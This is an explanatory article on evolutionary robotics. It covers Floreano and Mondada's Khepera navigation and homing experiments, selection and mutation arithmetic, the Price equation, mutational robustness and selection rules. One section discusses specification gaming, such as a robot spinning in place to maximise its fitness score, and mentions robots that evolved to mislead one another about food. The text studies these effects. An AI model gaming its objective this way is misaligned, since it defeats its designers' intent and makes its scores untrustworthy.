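# Evolving robot controllers by copying the best performers, and the unexpected behaviour this produces

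## Controllers, fitness scores and what is left undesigned

Evolutionary robotics produces control programs for robots, and sometimes the robots' bodies, by repeated selection and random variation. The experimenter starts with many randomly generated programs, measures how well each one performs, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the cycle, often for a few hundred rounds. The experimenter does not decide what the robot should do in each situation, as an engineer programming it by hand would.

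Selection acts on the controller, the program that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. It is usually a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Sensor readings enter at the input units. Each later unit multiplies the signals that reach it by the weights of their connections, adds them up, and squeezes the sum into a fixed range. The output units set the speed of the wheels. Two robots with identical bodies but different weights will behave differently in the same spot.

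The genome is the string of numbers or bits that encodes a controller, for example a list of all its weights. Experimenters keep a population of genomes, typically 80 or 100 in the early work, and call each one an individual. A generation is one round of scoring, selecting, copying and mutating the whole population. Mutation is a random change to a genome during copying, and crossover makes an offspring genome from parts of two parents' genomes. The fitness function is the rule that gives each individual the score, called its fitness, used in selection. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare it to a horse breeder's judgement in mating the fastest animals, except that a computer applies the criterion automatically.

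The idea of evolving machines is much older than the experiments on robots. Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and then trying another version to see whether it learned better. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he suggested that the experimenter could speed up the process by choosing mutations intelligently. He had already mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" in a 1948 report, which, according to Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, was published only after his death. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, trace the first algorithms to the late 1950s and most later ones to three independent lines of work: Fogel's evolutionary programming, Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies,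 and Holland's genetic algorithms. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates the first two to 1964 and 1965 and Holland's to 1975. The field stayed obscure for almost three decades, largely because fast computers were lacking. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, report that experiments on autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s. A group at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for a robot with a camera, hung from a gantry, and Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot called Khepera.

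### What "without explicit reward design" means

Selection always has some criterion, so the common description of this method as working without explicit reward design is true only in a limited sense. If every genome had the same chance of being copied whatever its controller did, the population would only drift.

Much reinforcement learning instead uses per-step reward, where the learning algorithm receives a number after each action and adjusts the controller so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Turing described a machine of this kind, in which a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely. Somebody has to decide which events are rewarded or punished.

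In most evolutionary experiments, each controller receives a single score for its whole lifetime, which might be half a minute of driving. The score does not show which turn or burst of speed earned it, and the controller does not change while the robot is running. These features do not sharply separate the method from reinforcement learning, because a designer of a reinforcement learning system can also withhold all reward until the end of an episode. An experimenter in evolutionary robotics can also calculate the lifetime score by adding up measurements taken at every step, as in both of the Khepera experiments below, although selection in those experiments acted only on the total.

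The criterion can also be survival and reproduction alone, with nobody computing a score on any timescale. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for processor time or for storage space in which to write their genomes. Those that last long enough to copy themselves spread. The designer influences this process through the environment, for instance by setting how scarce the resources are.

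Novelty search scores each individual by how much its behaviour differs from what has appeared before. Unlike a per-step reward, this score gives no information about which actions help with the task, and a behaviour that scores highly when it first appears will score poorly once it is common.

In all of these cases the designer still chooses the score (if there is one), the arena and the rules of copying. In their first experiment, Floreano and Mondada (1994) chose the width of the corridors, the length of a robot's life, the size of the mutations and the interval between sensor readings, and at least two of these choices mattered a good deal to what evolved. *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, their paper on the experiment, describes the human role as rather small, limited to the survival criterion and the overall structure of the network, which seems an understatement. They did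 not specify the behaviour itself, such as what the robot should do when a wall came into range.

### Collision-free navigation

Khepera is a round robot 55 mm across and 30 mm high, weighing 70 grams. It has two wheels that can each turn in either direction. Eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, detect nearby objects. Floreano and Mondada put it in a looping corridor 8 to 12 cm wide and tried to evolve a controller that would drive around without hitting the walls.

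The network had eight inputs, one per sensor, and two outputs, one per wheel. The outputs also fed back into each other, so that the wheel speeds depended partly on what the robot had just been doing. A genome of 20 numbers encoded all of it. At each step the computer evaluated

$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

where every quantity runs from 0 to 1. $V$ is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. $i$ is the activity of whichever proximity sensor is most active. The first factor therefore rises with speed, the second with straightness and the third with distance from obstacles.

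Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. A robot that spins on the spot with its wheels at full speed in opposite directions has $V = 1$ but also $\Delta v = 1$, so it scores zero. The square root increases the penalty for small differences, so a difference of only 0.04 between the wheel speeds lowers the score by a fifth. An individual's fitness was the average of $\Phi$ over its life.

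The 80 individuals of a population took turns controlling a single physical robot, each for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. Between individuals, the computer drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that a controller would not systematically benefit from where its predecessor had stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes. The experimenters ran three separate populations.

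In the first generations most individuals rotated in place, and the best ones crept forward in a straight line at about 2 mm per second. By around the 50th generation the best robots completed smooth laps without touching the walls, and over the remaining 50 generations they only got faster. According to Floreano and Keller, most robots in the populations could navigate without collisions in under 100 generations. The best individuals also coped with new objects, different lighting and other Khepera bodies.

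The formula leaves two features of their driving unspecified, the first of which is direction. The robot is round, its wheels turn equally well both ways, and $\Phi$ has two equal maxima, one for each direction of travel. Yet in every population the best robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front. In this corridor, robots that drove with the two-sensor side in front often failed to detect a corner or a wall beside them and got stuck, which lowered their average score. They therefore left few copies and soon disappeared.

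The other is speed. $V$ alone favours driving as fast as possible, and Khepera can manage 80 mm per second. The best robots peaked at 48 mm per second, even in open stretches, and did not go faster when evolution continued to the 200th generation. (Floreano and Keller put the evolved speed at about half the maximum; the 1994 measurements give 60 per cent, and a later paper by Floreano and Mondada gives roughly three quarters.) The limit came from the sensors, which updated only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot covers 24 mm between readings, and the sensors detect a wall only from 4 or 5 cm away. When the experimenters forced the evolved robots to go faster, the robots often collided.

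A rough calculation shows why this is enough to hold the speed down. Going from 48 to 80 mm per second would raise $V$ by two thirds, but a robot pressed against a wall scores almost nothing. A robot that drove at full speed but spent more than 40 per cent of its life stuck would therefore score worse than one that drove at 48 mm per second and never got stuck. Nobody had to work out the right speed in advance, because time spent stuck already lowered the lifetime average.

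### Homing

Floreano and Mondada described their navigation formula as very precisely engineered for the task. In their next experiment, reported in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, they simplified the formula and made the surroundings richer to see whether a more complex behaviour would appear that the formula did not describe.

Khepera operated in a rectangular arena of 40 by 45 cm in a dark room. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, and a black patch of floor beneath it represented a charger. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly whenever the robot passed over the patch. An individual's life ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps at most. Besides the eight proximity sensors, the network received two readings of ambient light, one of floor brightness and one of battery level. It had five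 internal units with feedback connections between them. The genome grew to 102 numbers and the population to 100 individuals.

The fitness function was now just

$$\Phi = V\,(1-i)$$

with the straightness term gone. The computer added up $\Phi$ over the individual's life, except while the robot was on the black patch, and divided the sum by 150 however long the robot had lived. Standing on the charger therefore earned nothing. (It would have earned close to nothing anyway, since the patch lay between two walls.)

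After 200 generations by Floreano and Keller's count, or 240 in the original paper, the best robots crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs. They went back to the patch when about 10 per cent of the charge remained, enough for about five steps, or less than two seconds. They stayed there only long enough to turn round and leave.

The division by 150 explains most of this. Suppose a robot earns an average of 0.6 per step while it is moving. If it never recharges, it lives 50 steps and scores $50 \times 0.6 / 150 = 0.2$. If it recharges often enough to live all 150 steps and spends ten of them on the patch, it scores 0.56. Recharging earned no points, but it gave the robot more time to earn them. This also explains the timing, since a needless visit uses up steps that could have earned points, and a robot that goes too late dies.

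Floreano and Mondada checked that the robots were not finding the charger by luck. They started the best individual of the last generation from four positions at equal distances from the charging patch. With a full battery it avoided the patch, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. When they switched off the lamps, it drove normally until the battery ran low and then went round in circles in the middle of the arena. One internal unit was barely active for most of a run and became steadily more active as the charge fell. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and heading. So the controller combined location and remaining charge, although no designer had built a map or a battery threshold into it.

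The robot missed the patch on its first approach from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres. A repeat with different initial weights reached comparable performance in 150 generations. When the experimenters added small obstacles to the arena, however, the robots never learned to recharge regularly. Introducing the obstacles only after homing had evolved helped a little, but after almost 1,000 hours the best individuals could reach the charger from very few starting points.

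The fitness formula had no term for recharging, but there was still a strong incentive to recharge, because the score grew with length of life and the experimenters had made length of life depend on the black patch. Floreano and Mondada noted that variable life length gave an advantage to individuals that found the charger. They described homing as one of several "sub-goals created by the agent itself", but the plainer description, that the setup rewarded recharging, fits the evidence equally well. The experimenters did not design how the robot recharged, including when it turned back, what route it took and which sensors it used. They also suggested dropping the fitness function and simply copying the individuals that lived longest. Selection would then be implicit, with individuals spreading because they survive and reproduce.

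### Specification gaming

Without the straightness term, a robot could also score almost perfectly at every step by spinning at full speed in the middle of the arena, which keeps $V$ near 1 and $i$ near 0. Floreano and Mondada pointed this out when they described the formula. A population that settled on spinning would have been an example of specification gaming, usually called reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which means scoring well on the stated criterion without doing what its designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

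Robots did not evolve to spin here, probably because spinning scored too low. A robot spinning in the middle of the arena never reaches the corner to recharge, so it dies after 50 steps with a score of at most one third. The experimenters estimated that a score of about 0.7 was achievable in practice, and only a robot that recharged could get near it. If they had divided each robot's total by the number of steps it lived, as they did in the navigation experiment, where every life had the same length, spinning would have been very hard to beat.

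Specification gaming is different from behaviour that is merely unexpected. Nobody planned the Khepera robots' moderate speed or their preference for one direction, but both helped the robots get round a corridor without crashing, as intended. Lehman and colleagues separate the two in their collection of anecdotes, with one category for misspecified fitness functions and another for results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. By that definition, spinning would not have been a surprise, because the experiment's designers had predicted it, but it would still have been gaming.

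The fitness score cannot be used to distinguish intended from unintended behaviour, because both raise it. Somebody has to watch the robot and compare what it does with what the designer wanted. This is easy for a robot meant to drive round a corridor. It is harder in experiments set up to find out what will evolve, because the designers have no single correct behaviour in mind. In later experiments of this kind, robots evolved to mislead one another about the location of food.

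## How evaluation, selection, copying and mutation work

The experiment in which robots came to mislead one another about food shows the loop in detail, because its designers published nearly all of its settings. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten simulated robots that looked for food, avoided poison and could switch on a blue light visible to the others. They ran four versions, combining either related or unrelated robots in a colony with selection of either individual robots or whole colonies. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from the version with unrelated robots and individual selection.

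### One generation of 1,000 robots

Each robot had two tracks, a camera with an all-round view, and floor sensors that could tell food from poison at close range. Its controller had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs. One input registered food and another registered poison. Each jumped to 1 on contact and then shrank by 5 per cent every 50 milliseconds, so the robot's memory of its last contact faded by half in about 0.7 seconds. The other eight inputs carried the average amount of red and of blue in each quarter of the camera image. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched the light on when its value was above zero.

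Every input connected to every output, so there were 30 weights. Eight bits encoded each weight, allowing 256 values between −1 and 1, so the genome was 240 bits long. About $1.8 \times 10^{72}$ different genomes of that length are possible, and a run of 500 generations tests at most 500,000 of them.

To score the robots, the experimenters ran ten trials of 1,200 steps for each colony. A step lasted 50 milliseconds, so a trial took one minute. A robot gained a point for every step in which it detected food and lost one for every step in which it detected poison, and its score was the total over all ten trials. The 200 robots with the highest scores, a fifth of the population, then became parents, and the other 800 left no offspring. Keeping a fixed top fraction in this way is truncation selection. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

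```
create 1,000 genomes of 240 random bits
repeat for 500 generations:
    deal the genomes at random into 100 colonies of 10 robots
    run 10 trials with each colony
    score = steps at food minus steps at poison, over all 10 trials
    parents = the 200 genomes with the highest scores
    repeat 1,000 times:
        draw a pair of parents at random
        with probability 0.05, swap their bits beyond a random point
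        keep one of the two genomes at random and discard the other
        mutate each of its 240 bits with probability 0.01
    replace the old genomes with the 1,000 new ones
```

The computer draws parents in pairs, but crossover happens in only 5 per cent of the pairs. In the other 95 per cent, the offspring is a mutated copy of one parent. One run needs half a million one-minute trials, or about 347 days of robot time, so selection took place in simulation. The experimenters transferred the evolved genomes to physical robots only at the end.

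Flipping bits is enough for a fixed-length genome that encodes only weights. Floreano and Keller also mention inserting, deleting and duplicating characters, which changes a genome's length. The choice of mutations limits what can evolve. Lehman and colleagues describe a virtual swimming creature with a small fin on its back that had no obvious use. The fin began as a large random block in an early ancestor. No mutation in that system could remove a body part completely, so when the block started to get in the way, a series of mutations shrank it to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it interfered least.

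### How fast a lineage grows and what it keeps

The growth and mutation figures here are calculated from the settings above; Floreano and colleagues did not report them. Two hundred parents produce 1,000 offspring, an average of five each. The number per parent varies because the computer draws parents at random, and about one parent in 150 produces none.

Suppose that one robot and all its descendants rank in the top fifth whenever there is room for them. Its lineage has 5 members after one generation, 25 after two, 125 after three and 625 after four. The lineage can then fill all 200 parental places, so every robot in the fifth generation descends from that one robot. Five generations is 1 per cent of the experiment. The size of the lead makes no difference, because a robot that scores one point above the cutoff leaves as many offspring on average as one that scores a thousand points above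 it.

The copies are rarely exact, however. At a probability of 0.01 per bit, a copy of 240 bits has 2.4 flipped bits on average, and the chance that it has none is $0.99^{240}$, or about 9 per cent. A parent therefore leaves $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ perfect copies. Even the best genome in the population more than halves in number at each generation, so it cannot persist however well it scores. (This assumes that a mutation always flips the bit, which the paper does not state. If it replaced the bit with a random one, half of all mutations would change nothing, and a parent would leave about 1.5 perfect copies.)

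A behaviour can last much longer than any genome that produces it, because many different genomes produce nearly the same driving. If a fraction $q$ of a parent's copies behave and score as it did, the parent leaves $5q$ such offspring. A rare behaviour spreads when $5q > 1$, which means more than one copy in five must keep it. Since 9 per cent of copies are exact, this requires about one in eight of the mutated copies to keep the behaviour too.

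With ordinary binary coding of the weights, this condition is fairly easy to meet. Flipping the most significant of a weight's eight bits shifts the weight by about 1, which is half its range. Flipping the second bit shifts it by about 0.5, the third by about 0.25, and any of the other five by 0.13 or less. About 40 per cent of copies have no flips in the top three bits of any weight, so all of their connections stay close to the parent's.

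The limit also restricts how many bits a behaviour can depend on. If a flip in any one of $k$ particular bits destroys it, then $q = 0.99^k$, which falls below one fifth once $k$ exceeds 160. Doubling the mutation rate would lower that number to about 80. Biologists call such a limit the error threshold, and Lehman and colleagues credit Eigen with first identifying it.

The value of $q$ determines both whether a behaviour survives and how common it can become. Even if all 200 parents show the behaviour, only a fraction $q$ of the next generation will, ignoring the occasional mutation that recreates it. With $q$ at 0.6, about 400 of the 1,000 robots in every generation have lost it. The population's average score can therefore stay well below that of its best members for as long as the experiment runs.

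### Selection intensity

Selection intensity, a measure from animal breeding, describes how strongly a selection rule acts on a trait that varies continuously. It is the gap between the parents' average and the whole population's average, in standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) If scores follow such a distribution, the top fifth begins 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and the intensity is

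$$i = \frac{\varphi(0.84)}{0.2} = \frac{0.28}{0.2} = 1.4$$

where $\varphi(0.84)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut and 0.2 is the fraction selected. So the parents score 1.4 standard deviations above average. A much harsher cut adds less than one might expect, since breeding from only the top 1 per cent would raise the intensity to about 2.7 while leaving ten parents instead of 200.

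Offspring do not inherit all of this advantage, because some of it came from luck, such as starting several trials near the food. Running more trials reduces the effect of luck. If luck in a single trial varied as much as the robots' underlying ability, selecting on one trial would produce parents whose ability was about 1.0 standard deviations above average. Selecting on ten trials would raise this to about 1.3, but would require ten times as much testing.

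Ten trials do not remove every kind of luck. Each robot had the same nine companions in every trial, and the food source had room for only eight of the ten, so a robot that happened to be grouped with poor foragers had an advantage that it could not pass on.

Selection of whole colonies is weaker still when the robots in them are unrelated. In this version of the experiment, the parents were all the robots from the best 20 colonies, including the poor performers. The average score of ten unrelated robots varies less than the score of a single robot, by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ if their scores are independent, so the parents' advantage would drop from 1.4 standard deviations to about 0.44. With the lights disabled, robots in this version foraged the worst of the four versions, which Floreano and colleagues attribute to differences in the efficiency of selection.

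### The Price equation

Selection acts on the score, but robots have many other traits, and what happens to those follows from an identity that George Price published in 1970:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\delta)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is any numerical trait, $\bar z$ is its average in the population, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual's number of offspring is $w$, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$ over all individuals, including those that leave none. For each individual, $\delta$ is the average $z$ of its offspring minus its own $z$, which is zero if copying preserves the trait. $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over all individuals in the parental generation. $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave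 more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

The derivation starts with an individual with trait $z$, which contributes $w$ offspring with an average trait of $z + \delta$. The new population average is therefore $\operatorname{E}(w(z+\delta))/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ leaves a numerator of $\operatorname{E}(wz) - \bar w \bar z$, which is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, plus the copying term $\operatorname{E}(w\,\delta)$. In the robot experiment, 1,000 individuals always leave 1,000 offspring, so $\bar w = 1$ and dividing by it has no effect.

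The quantities are easier to see with a yes-or-no trait. Lehman and colleagues describe robots that evolved to drive towards a light, some of them in reverse. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 robots drive in reverse, and that 90 of the 200 parents do. With $z = 1$ for reversing and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.30 in the population and 0.45 among the parents, and the covariance is the difference, 0.15. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the copies of reversing robots drive forwards and 2 per cent of the copies of forward-driving robots reverse. The copying term is then $-0.045 + 0.011 = -0.034$, and the share of robots that reverse rises from 30 to 41.6 per cent in one generation.

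This calculation doesn't include the experimenter's intentions. Any heritable trait that covaries with the score, even weakly, will spread unless copying errors destroy it faster than selection favours it. If a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, selecting the top-scoring 20 per cent as parents puts their average for that trait 0.14 standard deviations above the population's. Over twenty generations, this would add up to 2.8 standard deviations, provided that the correlation held and mutation kept supplying variation.

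The covariance can also arise without the trait being useful. Because only one pair in twenty undergoes crossover, offspring inherit genomes nearly whole. If the founder of a successful lineage had a useless habit, that habit spreads with the lineage until mutations disrupt it.

Heritability matters because the two terms can cancel. Lucky starting positions covary with the score, so the parents were luckier than average, but their offspring start from random positions again. For this trait, $\delta$ is negative among the parents by just enough to cancel the gain. The equation also accounts for only one generation and does not predict the covariance in the next, which may differ because the population has changed.

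A trait that lowers the score can persist if mutations that remove it also tend to damage something essential. Lehman and colleagues report an example from Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes in which individuals could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours but lowered their own score. When researchers increased this penalty, most populations soon lost the genes for secretion. Some populations consistently kept them, even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with metabolic genes, so a mutation that stopped secretion was also likely to damage the metabolism. Healthy individuals that didn't secrete the molecule would have had an advantage, but mutation hardly ever produced them.

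### Copying errors as a source of selection

Mutational robustness, the degree to which a genome's behaviour survives random changes to it, varies between genomes and is partly heritable. Imagine two lineages of equal size whose robots score equally well and are each copied five times per generation. One lineage keeps its behaviour in 60 per cent of copies and the other in 30 per cent. While both are rare, the robust lineage triples each generation and the fragile one grows by half. After three generations the robust lineage is eight times as large as the fragile one, although its robots never scored higher.

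van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how far this process goes. They considered a set of genomes that all have the same high fitness, and treated two genomes as neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. Any mutation that leads out of the set causes a large loss of fitness. A genome with many neighbours inside the set is robust, because many of its mutations are harmless. At equilibrium, their balance equation requires the growth rate of fit individuals, multiplied by the fraction of their offspring that remain fit, to equal 1. (The one-in-five condition for the robots is the same calculation with a growth rate of five.)

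Each genome in the set gains copies when its neighbours mutate into it, so genomes with many neighbours gain more than those with few. At equilibrium, each genome's share of the population is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' shares. In a chain of three genomes, for example, the middle one has two neighbours and each end has one. If the population were spread evenly, an individual would have 1.33 neighbours on average. At equilibrium, the shares are 29, 41 and 29 per cent, and the average rises to 1.41. In general, the equilibrium average equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which genomes are neighbours, and it doesn't depend on the mutation rate or the size of the fitness advantage.

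The theory was tested on simulated RNA molecules of 18 units, where fitness depended only on whether a molecule folded into a given shape. The main set contained 51,028 sequences. Each sequence had 54 possible single mutations, of which an average of 12.0 (range 1 to 24) left the shape intact. The theory predicted that an evolving population would settle at an average of 15.7, and it did, whether it started from robust or fragile sequences. This shift toward robustness disappears in very small populations, because nearly all individuals at any time are copies of one genome, which drifts through the set at random. The shift reached full strength when the population size times the mutation rate was about 500. The robot experiment produced about 910 mutated copies per generation, so robustness could well have mattered there, though robots' scores do not form a flat plateau like the one in the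 model.

Robustness can outweigh a better score. With the robot settings, suppose that one behaviour always ranks first but survives in only 15 per cent of copies. Each parent leaves an average of $5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$ offspring with that behaviour, so it dies out. A lower-scoring behaviour that still ranks in the top fifth and survives in half of all copies spreads, because each parent leaves an average of 2.5 offspring with it.

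Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of Digital Organisms at High Mutation Rates*, looked for this effect in self-copying computer programs. They evolved 40 pairs of populations. Both populations in a pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. They then set organisms from the two populations in each pair against each other at various mutation rates. The less fit but more robust variant always won once the mutation rate was high enough, according to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*. This is usually called survival of the flattest, after a picture in which height stands for fitness and a robust genome sits on a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes the switch to the more robust variant as a phase transition at a critical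 mutation rate.

*Relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that survival of the flattest is not the opposite of survival of the fittest, because robustness is a component of biological fitness, like replication speed. That is correct if fitness means success in leaving similar descendants. In evolutionary robotics, however, fitness usually means the score that the experimenter computes, and robustness can spread at the expense of that score.

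Robots that evolved to drive towards a light may be a hardware example of evolution favouring behaviour that is robust to mutation. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici had expected a classical design in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot steers towards the light with slight corrections. Many robots instead evolved to spin along an eccentric path that drifted towards it. According to Lehman and colleagues, genomes that produce spinning occupy an extremely large part of the space of possible genomes, while the classical design needs delicately balanced weights and occupies a tiny part. A random genome is therefore more likely to produce spinning, and a mutated copy of a spinning robot is more likely to keep spinning. Robustness to mutation cannot be the only reason spinning evolved, because spinning also worked better at high motor speeds, coped better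 with differences between individual robots and left fewer robots stuck in corners.

#### Code bloat

Genetic programming applies the same loop to computer programs whose length can change. In early experiments, the programs grew over the generations until running them to test their fitness made the process very slow. Lehman and colleagues report that much of the extra code was junk, which researchers could delete without changing what a program did.

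Junk code spreads because it absorbs mutations. Suppose that copying replaces one randomly chosen instruction, and that a program has 50 instructions it needs. Without junk, every replacement hits working code. With 150 instructions of junk added, only a quarter do. The longer program performs no better, but more of its offspring work as well as it does. (The protection depends on the number of changes per copy staying roughly constant as programs grow. If each instruction mutated independently at a fixed rate, as each bit did in the robot experiment, adding junk would leave the working code as exposed as before.)

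Bloat uses extra computing time and memory, but Lehman and colleagues regard its effect on mutation as more fundamental. In a program that is mostly junk, few random changes affect behaviour. This protects the program from damage but also makes improvements rarer, so adaptation takes many more generations.

#### Evolved mutation rates

Selection can also protect a genome more directly if the genome carries its own mutation rate and that rate can evolve. Researchers had hoped that selection would tune the rate to produce the fastest progress. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, using Avida, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for space. Their populations had 3,600 organisms with 100 instructions each. Organisms that could perform certain logic functions ran faster,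 and so reproduced faster.

The researchers first held the mutation rate fixed at each of 15 values, from one mutation per 100,000 copies to ten per copy, for about 15,000 generations. Fitness, here an organism's expected growth rate, ended highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy. Then they let the rate evolve. It finished far below 4.6 whether it started at 0.001 or at 10. In the populations that started at 10, it passed through the best value on the way down. Those populations ended with an average fitness nearly ten orders of magnitude lower than the populations with the rate fixed at 4.6.

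Clune and colleagues explained the result with a direct competition between organisms that mutated 4.6 times per copy and otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The organisms without mutations drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, and a lineage suffers this harm in every generation, while the rare improvements may take hundreds of generations to give an advantage. In the experiments with fixed rates, the rate of 4.6 did better than the others only from about generation 230 onwards.

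Lehman and colleagues, including Clune, write that evolution turned mutations off entirely, but in the original results the evolved rates were much too low rather than zero. The outcome also depended on the fitness landscape, meaning how fitness varies from one genome to its neighbours. In a simplified version of Avida where every step towards a better genome improved fitness, the evolved rates were close to the best value. They stayed close to it when there was a narrow valley of low fitness to cross, but fell orders of magnitude too low as the valley widened. A lower mutation rate makes it less likely that any descendant will cross the valley, which reduces the benefit of mutations and favours still lower rates. Clune and colleagues conclude that on complex problems a high fixed rate will often work better than one that evolves. Lehman and colleagues report that the problem goes away when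 selection is no longer for immediate improvement in fitness.

### Other ways of choosing parents

Truncation is one of several common selection rules, which differ in how quickly a single lineage can displace the rest. In tournament selection, the computer draws a few individuals at random, makes the best one a parent, and repeats the draw for the next parent. *Environmental influences on evolvable robots* uses a typical arrangement, with 100 robots, 50 new offspring per generation, and tournaments of two to choose both the parents and the survivors. Evolution strategies and population-based training, which researchers apply to large neural networks, use other variants of selection.

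The speed of takeover can be calculated if copying is exact, the whole population is replaced each generation and scores involve no luck. If a fraction $p$ of the population belongs to the best lineage, a tournament of $k$ individuals includes no member of that lineage with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the share of everyone else falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)^k$ in one generation. Starting from one individual in 1,000, the lineage takes over in about six generations with tournaments of five, and in about 13 with tournaments of two.

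Under fitness-proportional selection, each individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, so the size of a lead matters. *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots* used this method on 200 simulated swarms of 30 robots, scored by how well they foraged. If a lineage scores $r$ times as much as everyone else, the ratio of its members to the rest grows by a factor of $r$ per generation. A lineage with double the score takes about 20 generations to fill a population of 1,000, and one with a 10 per cent lead takes about 145.

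| Selection rule | Offspring of a single best individual | Generations to fill 1,000 places | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, top 20% | 5 | 5 | 1.40 |
| Tournament of five | 5 | 6 | 1.16 |
| Tournament of two | 2 | 13 | 0.56 |
| Fitness-proportional, score twice the rest | 2 | 20 | varies with the spread of scores |
| Fitness-proportional, score 10% above the rest | 1.1 | 145 | varies with the spread of scores |

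All the figures in the table are calculated, and the intensities assume that scores follow a bell curve. Truncation and tournaments of five give the best robot the same average number of offspring, but tournaments give lower-ranked robots more chance to reproduce. A robot exactly in the middle of the ranking leaves 0.3 offspring on average under tournaments of five, and none under truncation.

The Price equation gives the intensity of fitness-proportional selection as the covariance between $w$ and the score, measured in standard deviations. Since $w$ is the score divided by the average score, this equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent of the mean, the intensity is 0.2, a seventh of the intensity under truncation. Selection also weakens as a population improves and its scores bunch together. The intensity also depends on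 where the scoring scale sets zero, which is arbitrary. With scores of 200 and 220, adding 1,000 points to both would reduce the lead from 10 per cent to 1.7 per cent and lengthen the takeover from 145 generations to more than 800, but it would not affect truncation or tournaments. A robot that sat on the poison in the foraging experiment had a negative score, which fitness-proportional selection could not have used without adjustment.

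None of these rules guarantees that the best individual leaves any offspring. It leaves none in fewer than 1 per cent of cases under truncation at 20 per cent, in about 13 per cent under tournaments of two, and in about a third under fitness-proportional selection with a 10 per cent lead. Many experimenters therefore copy the best individual unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism. Without it, an exact genome would disappear at the robot experiment's mutation rate, because each copy leaves an average of only 0.45 perfect copies in the next generation. Adding one protected copy per generation would hold the genome at about 1.8 copies for as long as it remained the best. Exact copies therefore do not take over, and the genome's mutated descendants spread about as fast as they would without elitism.

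A stricter version keeps every parent until something better replaces it. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, each of 20 robot genomes produced one mutated offspring per generation, which replaced the worst parent if it performed better and was otherwise discarded. A lineage can therefore at most double each generation, so it needs at least five generations to fill 20 places and ten to fill 1,000. A mediocre genome can survive because of a lucky score. Running more trials makes this less likely, and in that study each robot had 16 trials at first and 32 in the last 500 generations.

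Fast takeover is a disadvantage when the path to a better solution passes through worse ones. Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida experiment in which Richard Lenski and others studied how the most complex logic function available, a test of whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, evolved. It evolved in about half of the populations. In several of them, the lineage leading to it included harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness. In Avida, an organism with half the usual fitness still reproduces, but more slowly, and its descendants may survive long enough to acquire the mutation that completes the function. If only the top 20 per cent of robots are copied, a robot whose score halved would usually leave no descendants.

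## Why high scores often come from unintended strategies

The experimenter usually has one behaviour in mind, but the fitness function measures only some consequence of it, such as distance covered, and quite different behaviours can have the same consequence. A lineage that scores well early can fill a population within a few generations, so it matters which high-scoring behaviour appears first.

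### Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Each body was made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network turned sensor readings, such as joint angles and contact with the ground, into forces at the joints. The genome encoded both the body and the network, so selection could change a creature's shape as well as its movements. A population typically had 300 members, and the best fifth survived each generation.

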